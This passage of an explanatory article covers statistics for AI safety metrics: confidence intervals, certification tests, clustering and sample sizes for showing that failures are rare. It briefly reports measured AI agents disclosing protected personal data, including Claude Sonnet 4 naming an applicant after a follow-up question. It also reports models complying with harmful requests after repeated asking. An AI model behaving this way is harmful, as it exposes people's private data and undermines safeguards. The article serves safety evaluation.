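# Statistical testing of AI safety metrics: confidence intervals, sample sizes and spurious associations

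## What does a safety metric estimate?

A safety metric measures how often, or how badly, an AI system fails in a specified way. Examples are the share of harmful requests that a chatbot obeys and the share of tasks in which an agent deletes a file it should have kept. Developers publish these metrics when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Each metric comes from a limited number of tests but is used to estimate how often or how badly the system will fail across a far larger number of uses. Statistics provides methods for making that estimate and quantifying its uncertainty.

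Suppose a company has built a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up accounts and answer requests by chat. The agent must not reveal one customer's data to another. Before launch, the company runs it on 1,000 test requests and counts the leaks. It might find none, or it might find ten. After launch, the agent will handle millions of requests, and the company wants to know how many will cause a leak.

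If *p* is the probability that a single request ends in a leak and *Q* is the number of requests, the expected number of leaks is *Q* × *p*. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this relation to turn test results into expected incidents. At a rate of 1%, a million requests produce about 10,000 leaks. If 1,000 tests produce ten leaks, the natural estimate is 1%, though the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. If they produce none, the natural estimate is 0%, which can be badly misleading. An agent that leaks on average once in every 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a leak, and it will produce about 1,000 leaks per million requests in use.

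### What the failure rate depends on

The quantity *p* is the failure rate: the probability that one trial ends in the failure that the testers are counting. A trial is one run of the system on one item, and an item is a single test question, prompt or scenario from a stated population of inputs. People often speak of the failure rate as a property of the model, as if it were like the model's size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that the number also depends on how the testers provoke the failure, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the idea a formal shape for tests that attack a system on purpose, and it carries over to other tests. In symbols,

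*p* = Pr[ *s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 ],

where *x* is a random input from the population *D*, *y* is the system's response under the test conditions *C*, and *s* is the rule that scores a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. A change in *D*, *C* or *s* changes *p*, even if nobody touches the model.

The same agent can have different failure rates on different populations of requests. Suppose the agent leaks in 0.1% of ordinary requests but in 5% of requests from people who pose as a relative of the customer. If these impostors send 20% of the test requests but only 1% of the real ones, the failure rate is 1.08% in testing and 0.15% in use.

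The value of a safety metric depends on its scoring rule. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran ten AI agents on 1,182 made-up office tasks, such as looking up a patient's blood glucose, and checked for personal data that the task did not require. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read such data in 20.56% of the cases and disclosed protected information in its answer in about 5.9%. Both figures come from the same runs. They differ because the first counts a failure when the agent reads the data, and the second when it passes them on.

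The procedure matters as much. After each task the researchers asked a follow-up question aimed at the sensitive item, and GPT-5.1 disclosed it in 25.38% of cases. In a scenario close to the customer-service example, Claude Sonnet 4 played a loan assistant at a bank and had to report the status of one person's application. Its search also turned up a second, fictional applicant whose immigration status was unclear. The agent left this out of its answer, but named him when the follow-up question asked whether any applicant had an unclear status. Without that question, a count of disclosures would have missed the case.

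The score also depends on how many times testers repeat each request. If they try each request ten times and count a failure when any reply leaks, an agent with a 1% chance of leaking on each independent try scores 9.6%. The model's instructions can also change the score. For example, a privacy instruction cut GPT-5.1's rate of reading unneeded data from 20.56% to 11.77%. A test that includes such an instruction measures the agent customers will use only if the company ships the agent with it.

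### The test items and the population behind them

Even after settling the population, the procedure and the scoring rule, the company could want to know either the agent's performance on exactly these 1,000 requests or its performance on the wider population they represent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this distinction into language model testing by assuming that a test's questions are a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes the empirical error, which testers compute from the data they have, from the expected error, which is the average over unlimited new data from the same source. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

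The uncertainty in a safety metric depends on whether it estimates the agent's performance on the listed requests or on the wider population of requests. If the agent always gave the same reply to the same request, one pass through the list would measure its performance on the list exactly. Language models usually vary their replies, so testers may have to run each request several times, but with enough runs the uncertainty about the list shrinks towards zero. Uncertainty about the population remains, because repeated runs add no new requests. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the replies, and repeated runs reduce only the second part.

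A fixed list is the right target when the company asks whether yesterday's software update broke anything. A forecast for millions of requests needs the population, and someone has to specify which one. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 18.35% to 22.96% around GPT-5.1's 20.56%. They wrote the templates for their cases themselves, had another model fill them in, and spread the cases over seven types of violation without regard to how often each type comes up at work. The interval therefore covers only the uncertainty about further cases made the same way, not how often GPT-5.1 would read too much in a real bank.

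### Confidence intervals and upper bounds

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. For ten leaks in 1,000 requests, the 95% interval for the leak rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe the values inside such an interval as more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided that every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

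A safety decision depends mainly on how high the failure rate could be, so testers often report a one-sided upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the stated confidence. After 1,000 independent requests with no leaks, the 95% upper bound is 0.30%. If the true rate were 0.3%, each request would pass with probability 0.997, and all 1,000 would pass with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5%. At any higher rate, a run with no leaks would be even less likely. The result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 3,000 leaks per million requests.

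### Testing against a limit

Whether 0.30% is good enough depends on a limit, which cannot be derived from the data. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs to which it applies. Testers then compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound does not exceed the limit. This way, the people who measure the failure rate do not decide what rate is acceptable. Suppose the limit for the customer-service agent is 0.5%.

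The same decision can be framed as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the claim that the testers try to reject. In safety testing, it is usually that the system is too dangerous, whereas in much of science it is that a treatment has no effect. For the agent, the null hypothesis is a failure rate of 0.5% or more. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up the certification of language models this way. A Type I error is a false certification, in which the testers declare the agent safe enough when its true failure rate is at or above the limit. A Type II error is refusing to certify an agent whose true rate is below the limit. Power is the probability of certifying an agent that is below the limit.

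With 1,000 requests, the company can keep the risk of false certification under 5% by certifying the agent only if it leaks at most once. An agent's chance of passing then depends on its true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Probability of certification | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | false certification |
| 0.5% (the limit) | 4% | false certification |
| 0.2% | 41% | correct certification |
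| 0.1% | 74% | correct certification |
| 0.02% | 98% | correct certification |

A test this cautious also fails some safe systems. An agent that leaks in 0.2% of requests is well below the limit but still fails more often than it passes. Only a larger test can raise its chance of passing without also raising the risk of certifying an unsafe one.

Making danger the null hypothesis puts the burden of producing evidence on whoever wants to launch the agent. Suppose the company instead made "the agent is safe" the null hypothesis and tried just 20 requests, with no leak. Nothing in those results would justify rejecting the null hypothesis, so the agent would go live, and testing less would make an unsafe agent more likely to pass. With danger as the null hypothesis, the same 20 requests are too few to justify a launch, because an agent right at the limit gets through them without a leak 90% of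 the time. Kaur derives the threshold for how much evidence to demand from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, together with the odds of danger before the test.

### What a p-value and a 95% interval do not mean

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model are true. If an agent leaks on exactly 0.5% of requests, the probability of no leaks in 1,000 requests is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. That is the p-value of a run with no leaks when the null hypothesis is a 0.5% leak rate.

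The p-value of 0.7% is the chance that a dangerous agent would finish the test without a leak. Its calculation assumes that the agent is dangerous, so the result can't be the probability that the agent is dangerous. Greenland and colleagues list this confusion first among their 25 misreadings. If 990 of 1,000 candidate agents leak at a rate of 0.5% and the other ten at a rate of 0.01%, then on average about seven of the dangerous agents and nine of the safe ones will finish the test without a leak. All of these agents have a p-value of 0.7%, but more than 40% of them are dangerous.

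A small p-value may also arise for reasons unrelated to the failure rate. The scoring software may have missed the leaks, or the team may have run the test five times and reported the one clean run. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions at once, including the assumption that nobody picked the result because it looked good. A large p-value does not prove the null hypothesis. The company that tried 20 requests has shown neither that its agent is safe nor that it is dangerous.

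The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over many uses. A single interval, such as the agent's 0.5% to 1.8%, either contains the true failure rate or does not. Giving a 95% probability that the rate lies in a particular range requires a Bayesian calculation with a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. The 95% also does not mean that 95% of repeat tests will land inside the original interval. Greenland and colleagues put that figure at 83% for two equally precise studies under ideal conditions.

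Training prevents fewer misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals than one would hope. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. In one of the studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. About 2% recognized that all six were false, and experience made almost no difference.

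### What a safety claim needs

Confidence intervals and statistical tests deal with the error from a limited sample. Having enough data is one of three requirements Kaur lists for a claim about safety in use. The test inputs must also represent the inputs in use, and the score must reflect a safety property that holds beyond the particular test items.

More data cannot make up for unrepresentative inputs. Suppose the agent leaks whenever two customers share an address, and no test request involves such a pair. The company could run a million test requests without a leak and push the upper bound on the leak rate close to zero, but that bound would not apply to the leak rate customers will experience. Kaur makes the general point that finding no failures in one population puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two.

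One way to build the link is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares two ways of forecasting how often a new model will produce disallowed content, one based on a uniform sample of past conversations and the other on conversations that the developers had picked out as difficult. The uniform sample gave the better forecast in six of nine categories of content, but in only two of the five categories whose real rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5. Even with the right inputs, the test environment may differ from the real one. The paper measures this by comparing GPT-5.4's rate in the simulation with its rate in production. Because both rates come from the same model, the comparison exposes differences in the set-up, such as simulated tools that behave unlike the real ones. For the customer-service agent, a test database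 with fifty accounts would be one such difference.

A score can also fail to measure safety, and neither a larger sample nor real traffic will fix that. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine testers who define bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and testers could estimate the rate very accurately, but it would have no bearing on safety. Plausible scores can have a milder form of the same fault. An agent that refuses every request never leaks data, so a count of leaks alone would rank it above every useful agent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct read unneeded data least often, in 6.77% of cases, but it also completed the fewest tasks, about 54%. The researchers therefore recomputed the rate for completed tasks only. It rose to 7.61%, still the lowest of the ten models, so unfinished tasks explain only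 a little of that model's good score.

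## How is a confidence interval for a failure rate computed?

Several formulas turn a count of failures into a confidence interval, and their results differ most when failures are few. For ten leaks in 1,000 requests, the formula most people learn first gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.6%, while the formulas statisticians prefer for small counts give 0.5% to 1.8%. The differences are easier to see in a smaller test, so suppose the company tries its agent on only 300 requests and the agent leaks on three.

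### The textbook interval

Call the number of trials *n*, the number of failures *k* and the observed failure rate *p̂* = *k*/*n*. Each trial scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Such a score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. In about 95% of experiments, therefore, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. Nobody knows the *p* inside the standard error, so the textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, puts *p̂* in its place:

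*p̂* ± 1.96 × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* ).

For three leaks in 300 requests, *p̂* is 1%, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.13% to 2.13%. The formula gives a negative lower limit, which is impossible for a leak rate, whenever a test of 14 or more items has one, two or three failures. The result is worse with no failures, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, whether the company tried three requests or three million.

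Both faults come from using *p̂* in place of *p*. If a run happens to have few leaks, the estimated rate is too low, and the interval is also too narrow because the standard error is calculated from that estimate.

### Three intervals for small counts

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the unknown *p* in the standard error and solves for it. A candidate rate *p* belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that *p* itself would produce. With *z* = 1.96, the condition is

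(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

This is a quadratic inequality in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For three leaks in 300 requests, the Wilson interval is 0.34% to 2.90%. It always stays between 0% and 100%, and it still has a width when there are no leaks (0% to 1.3% for 300 requests). Many recent tests of AI agents use it. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports a Wilson interval for every leakage rate, each computed from 936 tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the observed rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that operate a computer, where testers may run each task only a few times.

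The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934, does without the bell curve and works directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper end is the rate *p*ᵤ at which three or fewer leaks would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate *p*ₗ at which three or more would. In general,

Pr[ *k* or fewer failures | *p*ᵤ ] = 0.025 and Pr[ *k* or more failures | *p*ₗ ] = 0.025,

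where the probability of exactly *i* failures is C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. For the agent, these equations give 0.21% to 2.89%. With independent trials, the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The price is that it usually does so more than 95% of the time, and is wider than it needs to be.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the possible failure rates. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the rate follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution after *k* failures in *n* trials. The mean of that distribution is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the failure rate the testers would have observed with one more failure and one more success. For 3 leaks in 300 requests, the distribution is Beta(4, 298), and cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves 0.36% to 2.88%. Given the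 prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. A uniform prior is unrealistic for a customer-service agent, since it makes a leak rate above 50% as likely as one below, but the data from 300 requests largely override it.

The table compares the four intervals. Its last column shows each interval's coverage for an agent whose true leak rate is 1% of requests. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval would contain the true rate.

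| Method | 95% interval for 3 leaks in 300 | Coverage when the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.13% to 2.13% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.34% to 2.90% | 97% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.21% to 2.89% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.36% to 2.88% | 97% |

The textbook interval misses the true rate about one time in five, nearly always because the agent leaked only once or not at all. In those runs the whole interval lies below 1%, so the company would think its agent safer than it is. The other three intervals have almost the same upper end as one another. If the highest acceptable leak rate were 2.5%, the agent would pass only under the textbook interval.

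*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests robots that follow spoken or written instructions, uses the Wilson interval rather than the exact interval because Wilson is narrower. For the agent, the exact interval extends further than Wilson only at the lower end, which matters little to someone asking how dangerous the agent could be.

### How often the intervals hold the true value

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and, for each, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size. The exact interval contained the true accuracy more often than stated, while the textbook and bootstrap intervals contained it less often than stated at every size. The bootstrap resamples the observed scores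 thousands of times and bases its interval on the spread of the resampled averages. At 100 questions, textbook intervals with a stated coverage of 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%. The formula does worst near the ends of that range, and safety testers work near one of them. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with fixed rates, the most extreme was an accuracy of 95%, or a failure rate of 5%. An agent that leaks on 1% of requests is well beyond that. The table shows that the interval for such an agent has 80% coverage, in a test three times as large as their largest.

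The expected number of failures is a better guide to the textbook interval's reliability than the number of items, so a bigger test does not help if failures become rarer in proportion. An agent that leaks on 0.1% of requests produces three leaks on average in 3,000 requests, and the interval again covers the true rate only 80% of the time. If 30 leaks are expected, coverage rises to about 93%.

The Bayesian interval's coverage depends on how well the prior matches reality. When Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from narrow distributions around 17%, 50% or 83%, the intervals were wider than necessary in small tests. The excess width shrank as the number of questions grew.

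### Is the textbook formula ever good enough?

Miller recommends the textbook formula for language model tests. He argues that the central limit theorem applies to any test with many questions whose scores have finite variance, so the bootstrap is unnecessary in simple cases. His worked examples include HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that nobody should use the theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". They also point out that many large benchmarks consist of small sub-tests, each of which needs its own error bar.

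Miller is right that the textbook interval works well for large tests with middling scores. For a fictional model of his that answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly, the textbook and Wilson intervals agree to within 0.02 percentage points. His general formula, which estimates the variance from the scores, also handles partial credit, such as a harm score between 0 and 1. The Wilson and exact formulas work only for pass-or-fail results.

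Bowyer and colleagues are right that the textbook formula is unsafe for small tests, and their argument also applies to large tests of rare failures. They don't name a sample size at which the formula becomes safe, because it depends on the setting. They add that testers don't need to know it, since the better intervals are about as easy to compute and do no worse in large samples. A Wilson, exact or Bayesian interval is therefore the better choice for a pass-or-fail safety score with independent trials.

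### When test items come in groups

All four intervals assume that the trials are independent, but test items often come in groups, or clusters. Suppose the company wrote 100 scenarios and phrased each in three ways to reach its 300 requests. If the agent falls for a scenario in one phrasing, it will probably fall for it in the others, so the second and third phrasings add less information than new scenarios would.

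Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. If *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i* and *s̄* is the average score, then

SE²(clustered) = SE²(simple) + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) over all ordered pairs of different items *i* and *j* in the same cluster.

A pair adds to the sum when both items score above average or both score below, and subtracts from it when one scores above and the other below. If the results within clusters are unrelated, these contributions cancel on average and the simple standard error still applies.

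If all three leaks came from one scenario, they form six ordered pairs. A leak scores 1, which is 0.99 above the average of 0.01, so each pair contributes 0.99² ≈ 0.98 and the six contribute 5.88. The pairs of safe replies in the other 99 scenarios add only 0.06. Dividing the sum of 5.94 by 300² gives 0.000066. Adding this to the simple squared standard error of 0.000033 triples it, which raises the standard error from 0.57 to 0.99 percentage points, the same as for one leak in 100 independent requests. If the three leaks had come from three different scenarios, the sum would be close to zero and the standard error would stay at 0.57.

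Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three tests of ability. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column of the table gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ simple SE | Equivalent independent questions |
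|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP and RACE-H both group their questions by passage. This grouping reduces DROP's effective sample size to just over a tenth of its number of questions, but correcting for it hardly matters on RACE-H. The size of the effect therefore has to be estimated from the data, since it can't be inferred from the layout of a test.

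Clustered standard errors do not fix the textbook interval's other faults. If all three leaks came from one scenario, 1.96 clustered standard errors on either side of 1% give −0.95% to 2.95%. Counting each scenario once gives one leak in 100, for which the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 5.4%. The upper end of the corrected textbook interval is thus little more than half what it should be. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the simple nor the clustered textbook interval reached its stated coverage in small tests with clustered questions. Only a Bayesian model did so at all test sizes. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate.

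The clustered standard error also needs many clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a customary minimum of about 50 in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models. They note that with only 11 to 20 clusters, a statistical test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

A rough version of the correction is useful for planning. If clusters have *m* items on average and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the variance grows by the design effect,

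1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that 25 prompts per template with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so that 1,000 prompts are worth about 290. Kaur advises against putting that smaller number into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from cluster to cluster, deals with the correlation directly.

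### Why 100 items run ten times are not 1,000 trials

Repeated runs of one item are also a cluster. Suppose the company has only 100 requests, runs each ten times and sees ten leaks in 1,000 runs. How much the company can infer about other requests depends on how the leaks arise. In each row of the next table, the agent leaks in 1% of runs overall. The last column is 1,000 divided by the design effect for ten runs per request.

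| How the agent leaks | Correlation *ρ* between runs of one request | Independent requests that 1,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 0 | 1,000 |
| One request in ten leaks 10% of the time | 0.09 | 550 |
| One request in 50 leaks half the time | 0.49 | 183 |
| One request in 100 always leaks | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, runs two to ten repeat the result of the first. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends that testers of agents report this correlation, the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between tasks with the variation between runs of the same task. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models classified each item ten times, under 21 combinations of model and prompt. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten classifications were equivalent to between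 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More runs would have helped little, because the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

Miller gives a rule for when repetition pays. With *K* runs of each of *n* items, the variance of the average score is

( *V*ᵦ + *V*ᵣ/*K* ) / *n*,

where *V*ᵦ is the variance between items and *V*ᵣ is the average variance between runs of the same item. Repetition stops being worthwhile once *V*ᵣ/*K* is much smaller than *V*ᵦ. In Miller's example, the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester should first average the runs of each item and then compute the standard error from the *n* averages. Pooling all *K* × *n* scores as if they were independent would make the error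 bar too small.

For estimating the failure rate in a population, 1,000 different requests are always at least as informative as 100 requests run ten times. Repeating requests makes sense when new ones are expensive, for instance because experts must write them, or when the testers care only about a fixed list. It can also help when comparing two models on the same test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined many such pairs and found that the randomness of the replies usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions. Averaging over runs could therefore help testers detect much smaller differences between models. Wang's data all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the finding may not hold for safety failures.

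### Seeds, temperature and refusals

A language model picks each word partly at random. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, and the temperature sets how random they are. At temperature zero, the model always picks the word it rates most probable. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much these settings affect refusals by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each at four temperatures with five seeds per temperature. Another model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial answer or full compliance.

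Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 runs. With the temperature fixed at 1, 13% to 24% of the prompts changed label from seed to seed. Labels were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for prompts about self-harm. Some of the changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer, and when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

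For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95.1%. Larsen concludes that testers should run each prompt at least three times. This is sound advice for learning how the model treats a particular prompt. Repeating runs matters less for estimating the overall failure rate, because random variation between runs tends to average out across many prompts, and one run per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate for the settings in use.

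Majority labels can hide failures that the share of failures across runs would show. One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. A majority vote would record it as a partial answer, although the model complied fully 40% of the time. A user who wants a harmful answer can ask again. Larsen estimates that, among prompts a model obeyed at least once, the typical one needed only two attempts.

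Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's replies identical. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts still changed label between seeds, though part of that came from the model that did the labelling. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The way a server batches its requests can slightly alter the arithmetic, and even a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses. Special software made all 1,000 texts identical, but it slows the system down, and commercial services do not generally offer it.

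Even if a model's replies were perfectly repeatable, we would still be uncertain about how it handles other requests. In Miller's example, the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer is 1/12 from the choice of question plus 1/6 from the randomness of the answer, or 1/4 in all. At temperature zero, the model answers each question either always correctly or always wrongly. The random part disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang saw the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variance came from the randomness of the replies at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

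Changing the temperature can also change the failure rate itself. If the agent leaks on some request 10% of the time at its normal setting, its most probable reply may well be harmless, so a test at temperature zero could miss the leak every time. A higher temperature can also lower the rate. Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1, perhaps because their replies became less coherent. The company should therefore test its agent at the temperature its customers will use.

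### Mixed models

The methods so far summarise one system's scores with an average and an error bar. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, propose to model every individual result with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version for the leak test, the probability *p*ᵢ that the agent leaks on request *i* follows

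log[ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) ] = *μ* + *u*ᵢ.

Here *μ* is the agent's overall tendency to leak, and *u*ᵢ is how much request *i* raises or lowers it. The model treats the *u*ᵢ as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates the width of that distribution from the data. Averaging *p*ᵢ over the distribution gives the failure rate for the wider population of similar requests. When several systems take the same test, each has its own *μ* but all share the same *u*ᵢ, so every system's results help show which requests are hard.

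NIST tried this with 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). In the GPQA-Diamond results it reports, the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different error bars. For accuracy on the listed questions alone, the usual standard error was much too large, because it includes uncertainty about questions not on the list. For accuracy on the wider population, the usual interval was valid but the widest. Averaging several runs per question narrowed it, and the mixed model narrowed it further. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the listed questions but not in the wider population.

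The narrower interval depends on extra assumptions: the questions must resemble random draws from the population, the runs must be independent once the model has accounted for the question, and the assumed distribution of difficulty must fit. NIST notes that testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, but three leaks in 300 requests provide little data for that. If an agent always leaks when two customers share an address and almost never otherwise, its requests fall into two groups, which a single bell curve describes badly. The NIST tests measured accuracy, where right and wrong answers are both common, so their gains in precision may not carry over to rare failures.

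With enough data, the statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to the next. Two agents with the same leak rate can differ in the same way. If a few requests account for nearly all the leaks, the company can look for what those requests have in common, but it has no such lead if the leaks are spread thinly over all requests.

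## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

The best result the company can hope for is a test with no leaks, and how much that proves depends on the number of requests tested. About 300 requests without a leak are enough to show that the agent leaks on less than 1% of requests. The number needed grows in proportion as the limit gets stricter, so a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 requests.

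### The zero-failure rule

If the agent leaks with probability *p* on each independent request, it gets through *n* requests without a leak with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep the risk of false certification at 5%, the company needs a test that an agent right at the limit would survive at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1%, dividing ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005) gives 298.1, so the company needs 299 requests. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 requests, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956.

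For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the required number of trials is about 3/*p*. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

After 2,995 clean requests, the company still cannot rule out almost 1,000 leaks per million. To rule out more than one leak per million, it would need about three million clean requests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion runs, and proposes combining tests with mathematical proof. If a proof covers all inputs except a fraction *w*, testers need to sample only that fraction, and the number of trials is multiplied by *w*. Suppose the company could prove that its agent never leaks unless two customers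 share an address, and that 1% of requests involve such a pair. An overall limit of 0.1% then allows a leak rate of 10% within that 1%, and 29 clean requests of that kind are enough.

The formula also assumes that the scorer notices every failure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) allows for reviewers who may miss half of the violations in the transcripts they read. If they catch only half, showing that the violation rate is below 5% takes 119 clean transcripts rather than 59.

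*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software that estimates the ages of shoppers buying age-restricted goods. If no failures occur, test sets of 60, 600 and 1,500 minors correspond to upper limits of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2% on the failure rate. The paper points out that the formula unrealistically assumes the same failure probability for every trial, since a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old. The formula still holds for a random sample, because each randomly drawn minor has the population's average probability of being misclassified.

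Their procedure has a more serious weakness, which they acknowledge. They set the software's age threshold after the test, just above the highest age it estimated for any minor, so the software was certain to pass. The company would do the same if it adjusted a leak filter until it caught every leak in the test, then reported that the filter missed no leaks on those requests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) requires evaluators to fix tolerances and acceptance limits before they look at the results. The system's settings also need to be fixed by then.

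### Plans that allow some failures

A zero-failure test often rejects systems that meet the limit. If the agent's true leak rate is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, the probability that it handles 2,995 requests without a leak is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or 22%. The company would therefore have to reject it 78% of the time. Even an agent with a leak rate a tenth of the limit would fail about a quarter of the time.

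A larger test can afford to forgive a few failures. A guide to reliability testing from the standards organisation ASTM describes plans of this kind, which fix a sample size and a maximum number of failures. To choose them, the company needs two conditions, where *c* is the number of leaks allowed:

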